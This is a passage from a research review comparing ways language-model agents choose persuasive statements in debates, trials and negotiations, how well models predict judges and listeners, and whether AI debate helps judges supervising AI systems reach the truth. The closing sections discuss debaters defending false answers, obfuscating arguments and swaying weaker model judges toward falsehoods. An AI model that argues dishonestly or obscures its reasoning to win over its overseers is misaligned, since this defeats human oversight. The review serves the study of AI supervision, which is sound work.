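The naive prosecutor may also be weaker than a plainly prompted one would usually be. According to Aryan, it asks simple, direct questions "without leveraging psychological or strategic patterns". If its prompt includes that restriction, the experiment compares a prosecutor that tries to be strategic with one told not to be.

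The strategic prosecutor also uses more computation than the naive one. If each simulated conversation takes one call for the question, one for the answer and one for the verdict, the strategic prosecutor uses 30 calls per turn and the naive one uses one. Aryan did not test a prosecutor that uses 30 calls in another way, such as drafting 15 questions and scoring each. Aryan describes the experiment as a proof of concept, and it shows that search can help when a judge has an exploitable habit.

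### Gains in speeches with nothing left to anticipate

Wang and colleagues compared TreeDebater with a stronger baseline, Agent4Debate, which has separate agents that search for evidence, analyse the debate, write the speech and review it. Both systems used the same search engine and similar prompts but had no common limit on model calls.

In the first test, both systems wrote the next speech for the same unfinished debate. People recruited online listened to the two versions, rated how persuasive each was on a five-point scale, and said which was better. TreeDebater averaged 3.69 against 3.54 when both systems ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 4.01 against 3.47 on DeepSeek-V3.

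The preferences add up to 27 wins, 16 ties and 17 losses for TreeDebater with Gemini. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time, not counting ties. With DeepSeek, the totals were 33 wins, 20 ties and 13 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.5% of the time. TreeDebater's speeches were therefore probably better than the other system's with DeepSeek, but the Gemini result could be luck.

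If lookahead caused the improvement, speeches with more of the debate left should have gained the most. This table shows TreeDebater's lead in average persuasiveness for each speech and how many levels it looks ahead.

| Speech | Levels of lookahead | Lead with Gemini | Lead with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, for the motion | 3 | +0.09 | +0.82 |
| Opening, against | 2 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| Rebuttal, for | 1 | +0.12 | +0.45 |
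| Rebuttal, against | 0 | −0.40 | +0.18 |
| Closing, for | none | +0.27 | +0.82 |
| Closing, against | none | +0.50 | +0.82 |

The three speeches with lookahead gained 0.32 on average across the two models, and the three without it gained 0.37. Each figure in the table comes from at most 11 comparisons and has a standard error of roughly 0.4, so lookahead could have a real effect that these averages don't show. The rehearsal tree also supplies prepared arguments, which could help in any speech. But lookahead can't explain why the closings gained the most.

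Time limits offer a simpler explanation. TreeDebater times its speeches, but Agent4Debate had only a target word count. Just 13.5% of Agent4Debate's closing speeches with Gemini and 5.8% with DeepSeek fit within the limit. Wang and colleagues cut speeches off at the last complete sentence before the limit, so listeners seldom heard the end of Agent4Debate's closing speeches. One listener complained that one of them didn't "feel really closing".

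With Gemini, Agent4Debate also produced at least one invalidly formatted speech in 23% of its debates, for example by delivering its reviewer's comments instead of a speech. Wang and colleagues excluded those debates, which helped Agent4Debate, the baseline. A developer would still count such failures against it, but fixing them doesn't require predicting what an opponent will say.

The second test used full debates. Three listeners voted before and after each debate, and the systems debated each motion twice, swapping sides. With Gemini, opinion shifted towards TreeDebater in 46% of votes and towards Agent4Debate in 13%. There were only four motions, so these shares are 11 and 3 votes out of 24. With DeepSeek and seven motions, the shares were 40% and 30%, a gap of about four votes.

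With DeepSeek, TreeDebater also scored lower than Agent4Debate in rebuttals (3.71 vs. 3.81) and closings (3.38 vs. 3.57), although its closings had led by 0.82 when listeners compared two versions side by side. Wang and colleagues suggest that when both systems are reasonably good, listeners to a full debate rely more on their own views of the motion. On four of the seven motions, the same side won regardless of which system argued for it.

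The rehearsal trees are only one of TreeDebater's components. Wang and colleagues removed each kind of tree in turn, but they measured only the types of argument in the rebuttals. They did not test whether TreeDebater was less persuasive or won fewer votes without the rehearsal trees.

*R-Debater*, which has no lookahead, also outscored Agent4Debate in full debates, on every dimension of an automatic evaluation. So when a system with lookahead beats Agent4Debate, that doesn't show that lookahead is responsible for the win either.

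### Simulation against direct scoring in negotiation

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of these three results, or a comparison in debates or trials that uses 2026 models and gives every method the same amount of computation. The closest newer experiment is about bargaining. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate repeatedly with the same opponent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

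In one game, a buyer with a budget of 63 haggles with a seller whose costs are 43. In the other, two agents trade resources they value differently. The program calculates each agent's reward from the deal, so no judge is involved.

At each turn, the agent drafts five possible moves. One method has an evaluation model rate the drafts and picks the highest-rated one. The other simulates the rest of the negotiation for each draft and picks the one with the best simulated reward. The simulation uses a model of the opponent that bases its replies on earlier rounds. In most versions, the agent first thinks of five different strategies and writes one draft for each. Liu and colleagues also tested simulation with five drafts written without this strategy step, and a single long prompt that tells the model to do the drafting and simulating in its own reasoning.

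This table gives the improvement over plain prompting, averaged over both roles in both games.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking before answering | 6.8 | 5.1 | – |
| Drafting and simulating in one prompt | 1.8 | 4.6 | −0.1 |
| Five drafts, evaluation model | 6.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| Five ordinary drafts, simulated opponent | 7.5 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| Five varied drafts, simulated opponent | 9.6 | 16.8 | 9.7 |

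With varied drafts, simulating the opponent beat the evaluation model in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, game and role. The gap was larger than the two margins of error combined in only four of those 11, since each result averages ten runs. The exception was one role in the trading game, where Llama did better with the evaluation model.

The variety of the drafts mattered about as much as the simulation. When the opponent was simulated in both cases, replacing ordinary drafts with varied ones added 5.2 points on average. Replacing the evaluation model with simulation added 4.8, but this comparison is fair only if the evaluation model also chose from varied drafts, which the paper's labels suggest but do not confirm. If it chose from ordinary drafts, it should be compared with simulation on ordinary drafts, where each method won six of the 12 combinations.

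Explicitly telling a model to consider the likely replies within a single call worked less well than simulating them in separate calls in 11 of 12 combinations. This weakens one argument against lookahead, that a capable model already considers the obvious replies before it speaks. The models are from 2024 and 2025, though, and later ones may be better at this.

Simulation also used more computation. A negotiation lasts up to ten turns, so playing out one draft can take nine more calls, while rating it takes one. Simulation also drew on better information, because the agent had met the same opponent in earlier rounds. A defence lawyer may never have faced the plaintiff's lawyer, and also has to persuade a judge, whose decision is harder to calculate than the profit on a sale.

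An agent can also learn to anticipate outcomes before the conversation starts. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, trained a scoring model for conversations in which an operator urges a resident to leave home because of a fire. At each turn, the model picks the persuasion policy it estimates is most likely to end in evacuation. This worked better than a plain language model or one with generic retrieval, including in conversations with real people. The scoring model predicts the final outcome without writing out the resident's replies, so even if anticipating outcomes helps, an agent may not need lookahead to do it.

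In studies of debates and trials, agents that draft or plan before speaking tend to do better than agents that say the first thing they generate. LinguaGame reports that predicting what a listener will understand can be a better way to choose among given drafts than asking a model once to pick the best one, at least when annotators judge how well the draft fits. Nobody has compared simulating replies with a good reranker that uses the same drafts and the same number of calls, so neither the trial nor the debate results show that simulation is better.

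### An experiment that would decide the matter

The comparison could start from an unfinished debate or trial. One model call would write three drafts of the next statement and label each with its intent and strategy. Every method would then have six more calls.

| Method | Use of the six calls |
|---|---|
| Plain prompting | Private reasoning of the same total length, then one statement |
| Reranking | Six votes, one for each possible order of the three drafts |
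| Listener scoring | One guess at the intent and one at the strategy for each draft |
| Lookahead | One simulated reply and one simulated verdict for each draft |

Model calls vary in length, since a guessed intent may be a single digit while a simulated reply may be a whole paragraph. The researchers should therefore also give all the methods the same total number of tokens. Reranking and listener scoring could use theirs for reasoning before the answer.

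The plain-prompting agent writes its own statement, because choosing among three drafts would make it another kind of reranker. The comparison should also include a draft picked at random. Comparing that draft with the plain statement would show what the drafting prompt contributes, which the LinguaGame experiment did not settle.

A real opponent would then answer all four statements, and people would read the transcripts and decide who should win. Each person should see only one version of a case. The opponent should run on a different model from the one that simulates it, or the model would be predicting its own behaviour. Nobody should use the judges or the cases to adjust the prompts beforehand.

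This design solves the problem of different methods changing different turns. People judge every draft once, so researchers can use the same verdicts to compare all the selection methods, and could add another reranker later without recruiting more judges. The verdicts would also show how much the best draft improves on a random one. If the three drafts do equally well, no method of choosing among them can help, and the money would be better spent on more varied drafts.

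*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) uses a similar equal-budget design for headlines. It compares a panel of ten simulated readers with one generic reader, collecting the same number of scores per headline from each, and checks their rankings against experiments on real Upworthy readers. The researchers call the study exploratory because they had already examined some of the outcomes. To avoid this limitation in an experiment on debates, researchers should fix the prompts and analysis before collecting any verdicts.

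It would also have to be much larger than the existing ones. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 385 independent verdicts per method, and a rise to 55% requires about 1,560. Two methods that usually pick the same draft will have even closer overall win rates, so researchers should compare them mainly on the turns where they disagree. The verdicts should come from several hundred cases, because repeated trials of one case are not independent evidence about trials in general.

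Judging one statement at a time would miss plans that take several turns. Agents using the best reranker and agents using lookahead should therefore also argue complete cases against the same opponents, swapping sides, with the same budget per turn. Lookahead would be worth using only if it won more of these cases than the reranker.

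## How well models predict listeners, opponents and judges

Predicting a response helps an agent only if the prediction resembles the real response, so the dispute over lookahead depends on how well language models predict reactions. Researchers can test this without running a whole trial by asking a model how a person or another model will react, then comparing its answer with the actual reaction.

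### What perfect prediction could buy

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who can predict a judge perfectly. The judge initially thinks each defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and convicts if the evidence raises that to at least 50%. The judge therefore acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if an investigation always reveals the truth.

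The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant and also a share q of the innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7q is no more than 0.3, so the prosecutor sets q at 3/7, or about 43%. The judge then convicts in

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

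of all cases. No investigation can beat this. The judge's beliefs after the results must still average 0.3 over all cases, and every conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so the share of convictions can't exceed 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

In 100 such cases, the judge convicts 30 guilty and 30 innocent people and acquits 40 innocent ones. The judge is right 70 times, as often as if they had acquitted everyone, so the investigation benefits only the prosecutor. The judge knows this and still convicts after an incriminating result, because it makes guilt just likely enough to justify a conviction.

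The calculation assumes that the judge follows Bayes' rule and knows how the investigation works. It also assumes that the prosecutor commits to the investigation in advance and reports the result truthfully. If the prosecutor could announce an incriminating result whatever the investigation found, the announcement would carry no information and the judge would acquit everyone. Lawyers in simulated trials make no such commitment, since they choose each statement after reading the case file. The 60% therefore shows how much prediction could help under ideal conditions, and a lawyer agent is unlikely to match it.

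The plan also fails if the prosecutor even slightly underestimates the judge's threshold. If the judge actually requires a probability of 0.6, an incriminating result still produces a belief of only 0.5, and the prosecutor wins no cases. A prosecutor who knew the real threshold could win 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%. Planning for 0.6 when the threshold is 0.5 also gives a conviction rate of 50%, only ten points below the 60% that a correct prediction would give. When a prediction is uncertain, it is safer to choose a statement that would persuade a somewhat tougher judge than predicted.

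### Persuasion games between models

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built games on this theory. A sender model argues for a controversial claim, and a listener model gives its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The researchers tested seven senders on 475 claims, with Llama 3.1 8B as the listener. DeepSeek-R1 moved the listener the most, by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o moved it by 0.06 and 0.62 points.

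With a single message, the choice of listener made more difference than the choice of sender. These are DeepSeek-R1's results with three listeners:

| Listener | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

One message moved Mistral more than six times as far as Llama, while the best and worst senders were only 0.22 points apart with the Llama listener. Over three rounds, the choice of sender mattered more, with a gap of 1.04 points between the best and worst senders and 0.75 between the most and least persuadable listeners. Llama moved least after one message, but Qwen moved least after three rounds, so a correct prediction about one message may not show which listener will be hardest to persuade over several rounds.

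According to the theory, persuasion works best on undecided listeners. In the prosecutor's case, the highest possible conviction rate is twice the judge's initial belief in guilt, up to a belief of 0.5. A judge who starts at 0.05 will convict at most 10% of the time, and one who starts above 0.5 needs no persuading. Cheng and You similarly found the largest gains among listeners whose initial confidence in the claim was medium to high.

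They also found that the larger models' messages became more varied over a conversation, which they interpret as a sign of strategic disclosure. But a sender can vary its messages without deciding strategically what to reveal. The sender's score measures how far the listener moved, so it doesn't show how close the sender came to the best possible result. In the training games, the sender's prompt includes the true state, so nothing commits the sender to a rule in advance.

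Cheng and You then trained a small Llama model to persuade the Llama 3.1 listener. Over three rounds, its gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 with that listener, from 1.34 to 1.67 with Mistral, and from 0.80 to 0.86 with Qwen. The training also helped with the two listeners it hadn't targeted, though by different amounts. All the listeners were models; forty-five people read transcripts and judged the listener's decisions, but nobody tried to persuade them.

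### How a judge weighs evidence

Human judges don't always follow Bayes' rule. The economist David Grether's model describes two common departures from it. Expressed as odds, it is

odds after the evidence = (odds before)<sup>α</sup> × (likelihood ratio)<sup>β</sup>,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. With α and β both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule. A judge with β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and one with α below 1 pays too little attention to the initial odds.

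Predicting how a judge reasons can matter as much as predicting which facts the judge will accept. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, for example, would fail with a judge who reacts too little to evidence. The initial odds of guilt are 3/7, and an incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so a Bayesian judge reaches odds of 1, or a probability of 0.5. A judge with β = 0.5 uses the square root of that ratio, reaches a probability of only 0.40 and acquits. A prosecutor who knew this could choose an investigation that incriminates 18% of innocent defendants instead of 43%. The prosecutor would then win 43% of cases.

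Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tested whether a language model can play judges who reason in different ways. They divided trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into pieces of evidence. A model playing the court received the evidence over three rounds, with a prompt describing how to update its belief in the defendant's guilt.

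Some large models followed these instructions well. A cautious rule pulls every belief back towards a reference point, so the court should react less to evidence. When the evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first, GPT-5 convicted after the first round in 87% of cases under Bayes' rule and 26% under the cautious rule. Claude Sonnet 4's conviction rate fell from 87% to 37%, while that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B barely changed, from 47% to 41%. But GPT-OSS-120B, also a large model, convicted slightly more often under the cautious rule.

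The order of the evidence affected every model. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence should lead to the same belief in any order, but the models convicted more often when the prosecution's strongest evidence came first, even when instructed to follow the rule. Human judges may be sensitive to order too, but not necessarily to the same degree. If the defence plans the order of its arguments by simulating the judge with a model, it may choose an order that works on the model but not on the real judge.

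Cheng and colleagues trained three small models to follow the rules more closely by rewarding them for matching the beliefs that the equations produce. This cut their average error by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 0.237 to 0.175. That is still large for a judge who convicts at 0.5, because a true belief of 0.6 could easily come out below that threshold.

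They also compared simulated verdicts with real ones, using 56,623 Old Bailey cases from 446 court sessions. They estimated α and β for each session from its verdicts and put them in the prompt. With stronger models, this matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better than asking the model to adopt a judge's persona. This is some of the best evidence that a simulated judge can be made more realistic, but the method requires a record of earlier verdicts, which a lawyer facing an unfamiliar judge won't have. The study also attributes each session's verdicts to a judge, although juries decided Old Bailey cases.

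An agent that doesn't know a judge's habits can prepare for several kinds of judge. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade a mixture of simulated decision-makers, only some of whom followed Bayes' rule. These models changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on Bayesian listeners, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. As with the prosecutor's threshold, allowing for some variation worked better than planning for one kind of judge.

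### Ranking debate speeches

An agent choosing among drafts only needs to rank them correctly. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 631 opening debate speeches. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening for its side.

Strong models often ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen2.5 72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a much older language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. An error like this matters if an agent has to predict whether a speech will win, but not if it only has to pick the better of two drafts and the order is right.

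Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. Above that size, some agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Newer or more expensive models were not always better. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for example, did worse than several others. Most of the larger models did slightly better when asked for a short justification before the score.

Ranking these speeches is probably easier than ranking drafts in a debate. The speeches range from GPT-2 text and strings of joined-up arguments to the work of expert debaters, while three drafts by one model may differ by only a sentence or two. The speeches are also all opening speeches, so none of them has to answer an opponent. A model that can tell an expert's speech from GPT-2's may still be unable to tell which of three competent objections to the receipts will work best.

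### What an answer gives away under cross-examination

In a cross-examination, a lawyer questions the other side's witness, so an evasive answer may be sensible. In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) tested whether language models can identify when such an answer helps the witness. They collected 3,325 pairs of questions and answers from the American trials of the West Memphis Three in 1994, O.J. Simpson in 1995 and two Enron executives in 2006.

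In one exchange, a prosecutor asks an expert on police coercion how many states and courts have refused to accept him as an expert. He replies that no state has, which supports his credibility. When the prosecutor asks again about courts, the expert admits that one rejected a line of testimony related to his. Both answers are clear and relevant, but the second helps the prosecutor.

The scoring system records what each answer commits the witness to and gives the answer two scores, which the researchers call Benefit at Turn and Penalty at Turn. A helpful answer earns a benefit of 1 and a neutral one 0.5. A harmful answer gets a penalty of 1, and one that doesn't address the question gets a penalty of 0.5. A helpful answer also gets a penalty if it is unclear, irrelevant or hard to believe, while vagueness can make a harmful admission less damaging. If the witness contradicts an earlier answer,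 the penalty grows with the benefits the witness has accumulated. A third measure tracks the difference between the running totals of the two scores.

Three annotators applied this system to about 800 turns. On a shared set of turns, they agreed fairly well about what kind of commitment each answer made (kappa 0.59) but much less about which side was winning (kappa 0.29). This disagreement limits how well any simulated judge can do, because no single prediction can match several people who disagree. An agent would do better to predict the particular judge it faces.

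The benefit and penalty scores predicted an individual annotator's view of who was winning with an AUC of 0.80. Given one turn where the annotator thought the witness was winning and one where the annotator thought the questioner was, the scores rank the two correctly 80% of the time. The best language model, asked directly, reached 0.68, which is better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The comparison favors the scores, however, because the annotators who judged the winner also supplied the ratings behind them.

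Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models generally understand strategic language poorly. In one case, a lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she falsified an incident report, and she replies that, to her knowledge, a colleague once corrected one. GPT-4o identified the answer as evasive but judged that it hurt her. The researchers argue that it helps her avoid the charge, at least for now. A lawyer agent with the same weakness would underestimate how much such answers help the witness it is simulating.

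Larger models agreed with the annotators more closely, especially about which answers were helpful. Models designed to reason at length often did worse, especially at recognising harmful answers. They mistook attempts at damage control for real gains and had trouble with witnesses who contradicted themselves. General guidelines or worked examples made little difference for Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size.

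These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer reasoning models may do better. GPT-5 could follow different rules for weighing evidence, which is encouraging, but in that test it was told which rule to follow. In a cross-examination, the model has to work out what the witness is trying to do.

### Predicting the listener's objections

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained a small model with 3 billion parameters to persuade a listener using predictions about that listener. The persuader first lists possible objections to its claim. A separate predictor then reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the listener agrees with three of them. The persuader sees the objections and the estimates before it writes its next argument. For example, the estimates might suggest that the listener firmly believes one objection to the receipts but is unsure about another.

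The predictor learned from a Qwen listener's stated opinions during earlier conversations. It chose the right answer on a five-point scale 59.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for GPT-4o with a prompt and 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o's answers were often far off, with a mean squared error of 2.27. Always answering "neutral" would give an error of 2.0 if the five answers are equally common, as the results for random guessing suggest. The trained predictor's error was 1.62, only modestly better than always answering "neutral".

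Han and colleagues report a relative gain of 39.4% over "much larger baselines, like GPT-4o", but that figure is the gain over GPT-4o alone. The Qwen version of their persuader moved listeners by an average of 17.5 points out of 100, well above GPT-4o's 12.5 but close to Gemma 3 27B's 17.3 and DeepSeek-R1's 17.0. A Llama version reached 24.4. Most of its advantage came from training, since it scored 12.4 before training and 21.8 after training without any predictions.

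The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the system. This table shows how far each version of the Qwen persuader moved the Qwen listener, averaged over three sets of topics.

| Version | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 |
| Trained without predictions | 14.7 |
| Trained with objections only | 11.9 |
| Trained with objections and predicted agreement | 19.2 |
| Trained with objections and the listener's real answers | 19.4 |

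The persuader did worse with only a list of objections than with no predictions at all. The list helped only when the persuader also knew roughly which objections the listener believed. Replacing the predictions with the listener's real answers barely improved its results, even though the predictor was wrong about 40% of the time.

The persuader also had to learn how to use the predictions. Adding them to the prompt of an untrained Qwen model slightly reduced its score. They raised GPT-4o's score from 10.2 to 11.7, but prompting it to think longer raised the score to 12.1. Just pasting predictions into a prompt may therefore help little, even if the predictions are good.

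Adding predictions helped less reliably with unfamiliar listeners. With the Qwen listener, it improved on training alone by 4.5 points for the Qwen persuader and 4.8 for the Llama persuader. With a Llama listener, it lowered the Qwen persuader's result by 1.6 points and raised the Llama persuader's by 1.2. With Phi-4 as the listener, it raised their results by 5.8 and 1.7 points, respectively, but the Qwen persuader's gain mostly offset a loss from training.

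Every listener was a language model. People read 100 finished conversations and guessed the listener's final opinion in each. Their guesses matched the listener's own answer 78% of the time. This suggests that the listener's opinions were usually clear from what it said, but it doesn't show that the same arguments would persuade a person.

Predicting roughly what an opponent might argue is easier. Han and colleagues compared the small persuader's predicted objections with the ones the listeners would have raised themselves, and the average similarity in meaning was about 74%. But claims on the same topic tend to be similar anyway, and similar claims can still differ in the detail that decides an argument. "The receipts are genuine" and "the payment records show that the receipts are genuine" are close in meaning, but only the second mentions the records that could defeat the objection.

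TreeDebater found similar claims in its rehearsal trees for more than half of its possible actions. It therefore often had relevant material ready, which is useful even when it hasn't predicted the opponent's exact reply. The figure doesn't show that it predicted half of the opponent's replies, because the actions include reinforcing its own points.

### Whether weak prediction is good enough

A sceptic could argue from these results that models predict too poorly for lookahead to work. GPT-4o misread the flight attendant's answer, and it estimated a listener's opinions less accurately than always guessing the same value would. In lookahead, a model has to both produce a plausible reply and judge it sensibly, and errors build up with every simulated turn.

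A supporter could answer that the agent only needs to rank three drafts, and that scores that are often wrong can still help it choose better statements, on average, than it would at random. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's real preferences, and both follow a normal distribution, the agent will pick the best of three drafts about 53% of the time and the worst about 16%, compared with 33% each for a random choice.

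But ranking drafts directly doesn't require a simulated reply, so this argument supports reranking as much as lookahead. Suppose a model's rating of a draft correlates at 0.3 with the final verdict when the model is given only the draft, and at 0.6 when it is also given the opponent's real reply. If a simulated reply matches the real one half the time and is useless otherwise, the correlation with lookahead is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the extra model calls don't improve the rating. Lookahead is better only if more than half of the simulated replies match, or if the wrong ones are still partly informative. Simulating a second reply with the same accuracy would make lookahead less likely to help, unless adding that reply made the ratings much more accurate.

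The evidence supports ranking drafts more than it supports deep search. In *ToMAP*, a predictor that was wrong 40% of the time gave nearly the same benefit as the listener's real answers, and in *Debatable Intelligence*, strong models ranked speeches much as people did. But neither study tested closely matched drafts on a human judge or predictions several turns ahead. The *ToMAP* predictor and the Old Bailey simulation, the two successful uses of prediction about a particular decision-maker, both relied on records of earlier reactions. A developer with such records for a judge could use them to rank drafts immediately, and could add one simulated reply if it improved the ranking on cases left out of the training data.

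## Whether more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth

A better way of choosing statements helps whichever side uses it, including the wrong one. Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether this leads judges to better verdicts. Most of the evidence therefore comes from work on debate as a way to supervise AI systems, where the aim is for the judge to find the right answer.

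### Why the honest side might gain more

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The proposal rests on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the liar has to keep defending a false story while the opponent only has to show one place where it fails. A judge who would never have found the flaw alone may still recognise it when the opponent points it out.

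A dishonest debater may make an argument that is persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) studies formats in which the debaters break a hard problem into simpler parts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring the quality of a debate format by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer.

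Khan and colleagues give each debater two Elo ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect ones. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge's expected accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings. This table uses invented ratings to show how selection could change that gap.

| | Correct side | Incorrect side | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft per statement | 100 | 0 | 64% |
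| Selection helps both sides equally | 200 | 100 | 64% |
| Selection helps the correct side more | 250 | 100 | 70% |
| Selection helps the incorrect side more | 200 | 150 | 57% |

Better selection therefore improves verdicts only if it does more for true claims than for false ones.

### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Early support came from Khan and colleagues' debates, in which the judge had to choose between two answers about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert defends one assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. These are the judges' accuracies when debaters and consultants chose each statement from sixteen drafts:

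| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also compared 20 debaters of different strengths. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the bigger its advantage when it defended the correct answer, and the more accurate the judge became. Consultants chose their statements in the same way but had no opponent. As the number of drafts grew, consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and the judge became less accurate.

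Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that the judge in those consultancies was too agreeable, siding with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. They trained a judge model to be less agreeable, then trained a small Llama model to debate in front of it. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches, and the program played out the rest of the debate after each. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the debater's side at the end, and the debater learned to prefer speeches with higher scores. The program uses this lookahead only in training.

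The trained debater beat the version it started from 82.5% of the time, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The training never used the correct answers. A consultant trained on the same judge also became more persuasive, winning about 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues then separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of refutation.

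| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Seven of the nine points gained in moving from single consultancy to debate appear even when neither side answers the other. The other two may reflect differences in how the consultants and debaters were trained, rather than refutation. Debates with only one speech per side, in which nobody could reply, produced equally accurate verdicts. Either these small debaters were poor at refutation or the judge didn't benefit from reading it. Either way, the judge improved mainly by comparing two sets of evidence, a less ambitious mechanism than the one Irving and colleagues proposed.

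Having an opponent also changed what the models learned. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while trained consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The debaters apparently learned arguments that persuade judges in general, while the consultants partly learned the quirks of one judge.

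Hiding evidence from the judge gives the correct side an advantage, since a story usually contains more quotations that support the right answer. It also leaves the judge with more to learn from a debate than a judge who has already read the whole case file.

### What people and models gain from a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* studies judges who may start with a mistaken belief but have no text hidden from them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, each divided into ten subtopics. In every debate, one copy defended a true statement and the other a false one. The researchers collected 507 human decisions over five experiments. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate or consultancy, and chose again.

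| What people did | Before | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, later discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, later discussed it with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Took part in a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Accuracy rose in every group that read a debate, but only the first rise was statistically significant (p = .028). Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate.

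The first result probably overstates the benefit. The percentages fit 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it, so this group started well below chance. If the debate had only left them guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, and that rise would be more than half of the improvement. The second and third groups started near 50% and gained 11 and 4 points. Combining the first three groups, using the group sizes that best fit their percentages, gives a rise from about 48% to 59%, which is probably a better estimate. The direct comparison with consultancy is also weak, because a nine-point difference in final accuracy between groups of this size could easily be chance.

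People were right more often when they were highly confident after a debate. In the researchers' pooled data, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those where the judge reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements reached that level, so a supervisor who accepted only those would have to leave most questions open.

Model judges started with much higher accuracy, and debate affected them less consistently:

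| Model judge | Before | After a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The rise for GPT-5.2 (p = .044) and the fall for the small Gemma model were statistically significant, while the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was just short of significance (p = .068). The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge new information. The relevant facts were probably in these models' training data, so a debate added little information and exposed them to a skilled argument for the false statement.

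The researchers also instructed judges to hold a true or false general belief about the subject. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate when the belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it was false (13.1% to 8.1%), so its answers moved further toward the assigned belief in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy across both kinds of belief rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. The researchers told judges to answer from their assigned belief but to change it for a good enough reason, and models may have resolved that conflict in different ways. The true and false statements also came from the researchers, and experts in each field did not check them.

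Debaters may also be more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. An earlier paper by Carro and colleagues, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), found this effect on subjective questions. The effect will tend to help the true side if a model's beliefs are mostly true, but it will help the false side when both debaters share a false belief.

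### More than one judge

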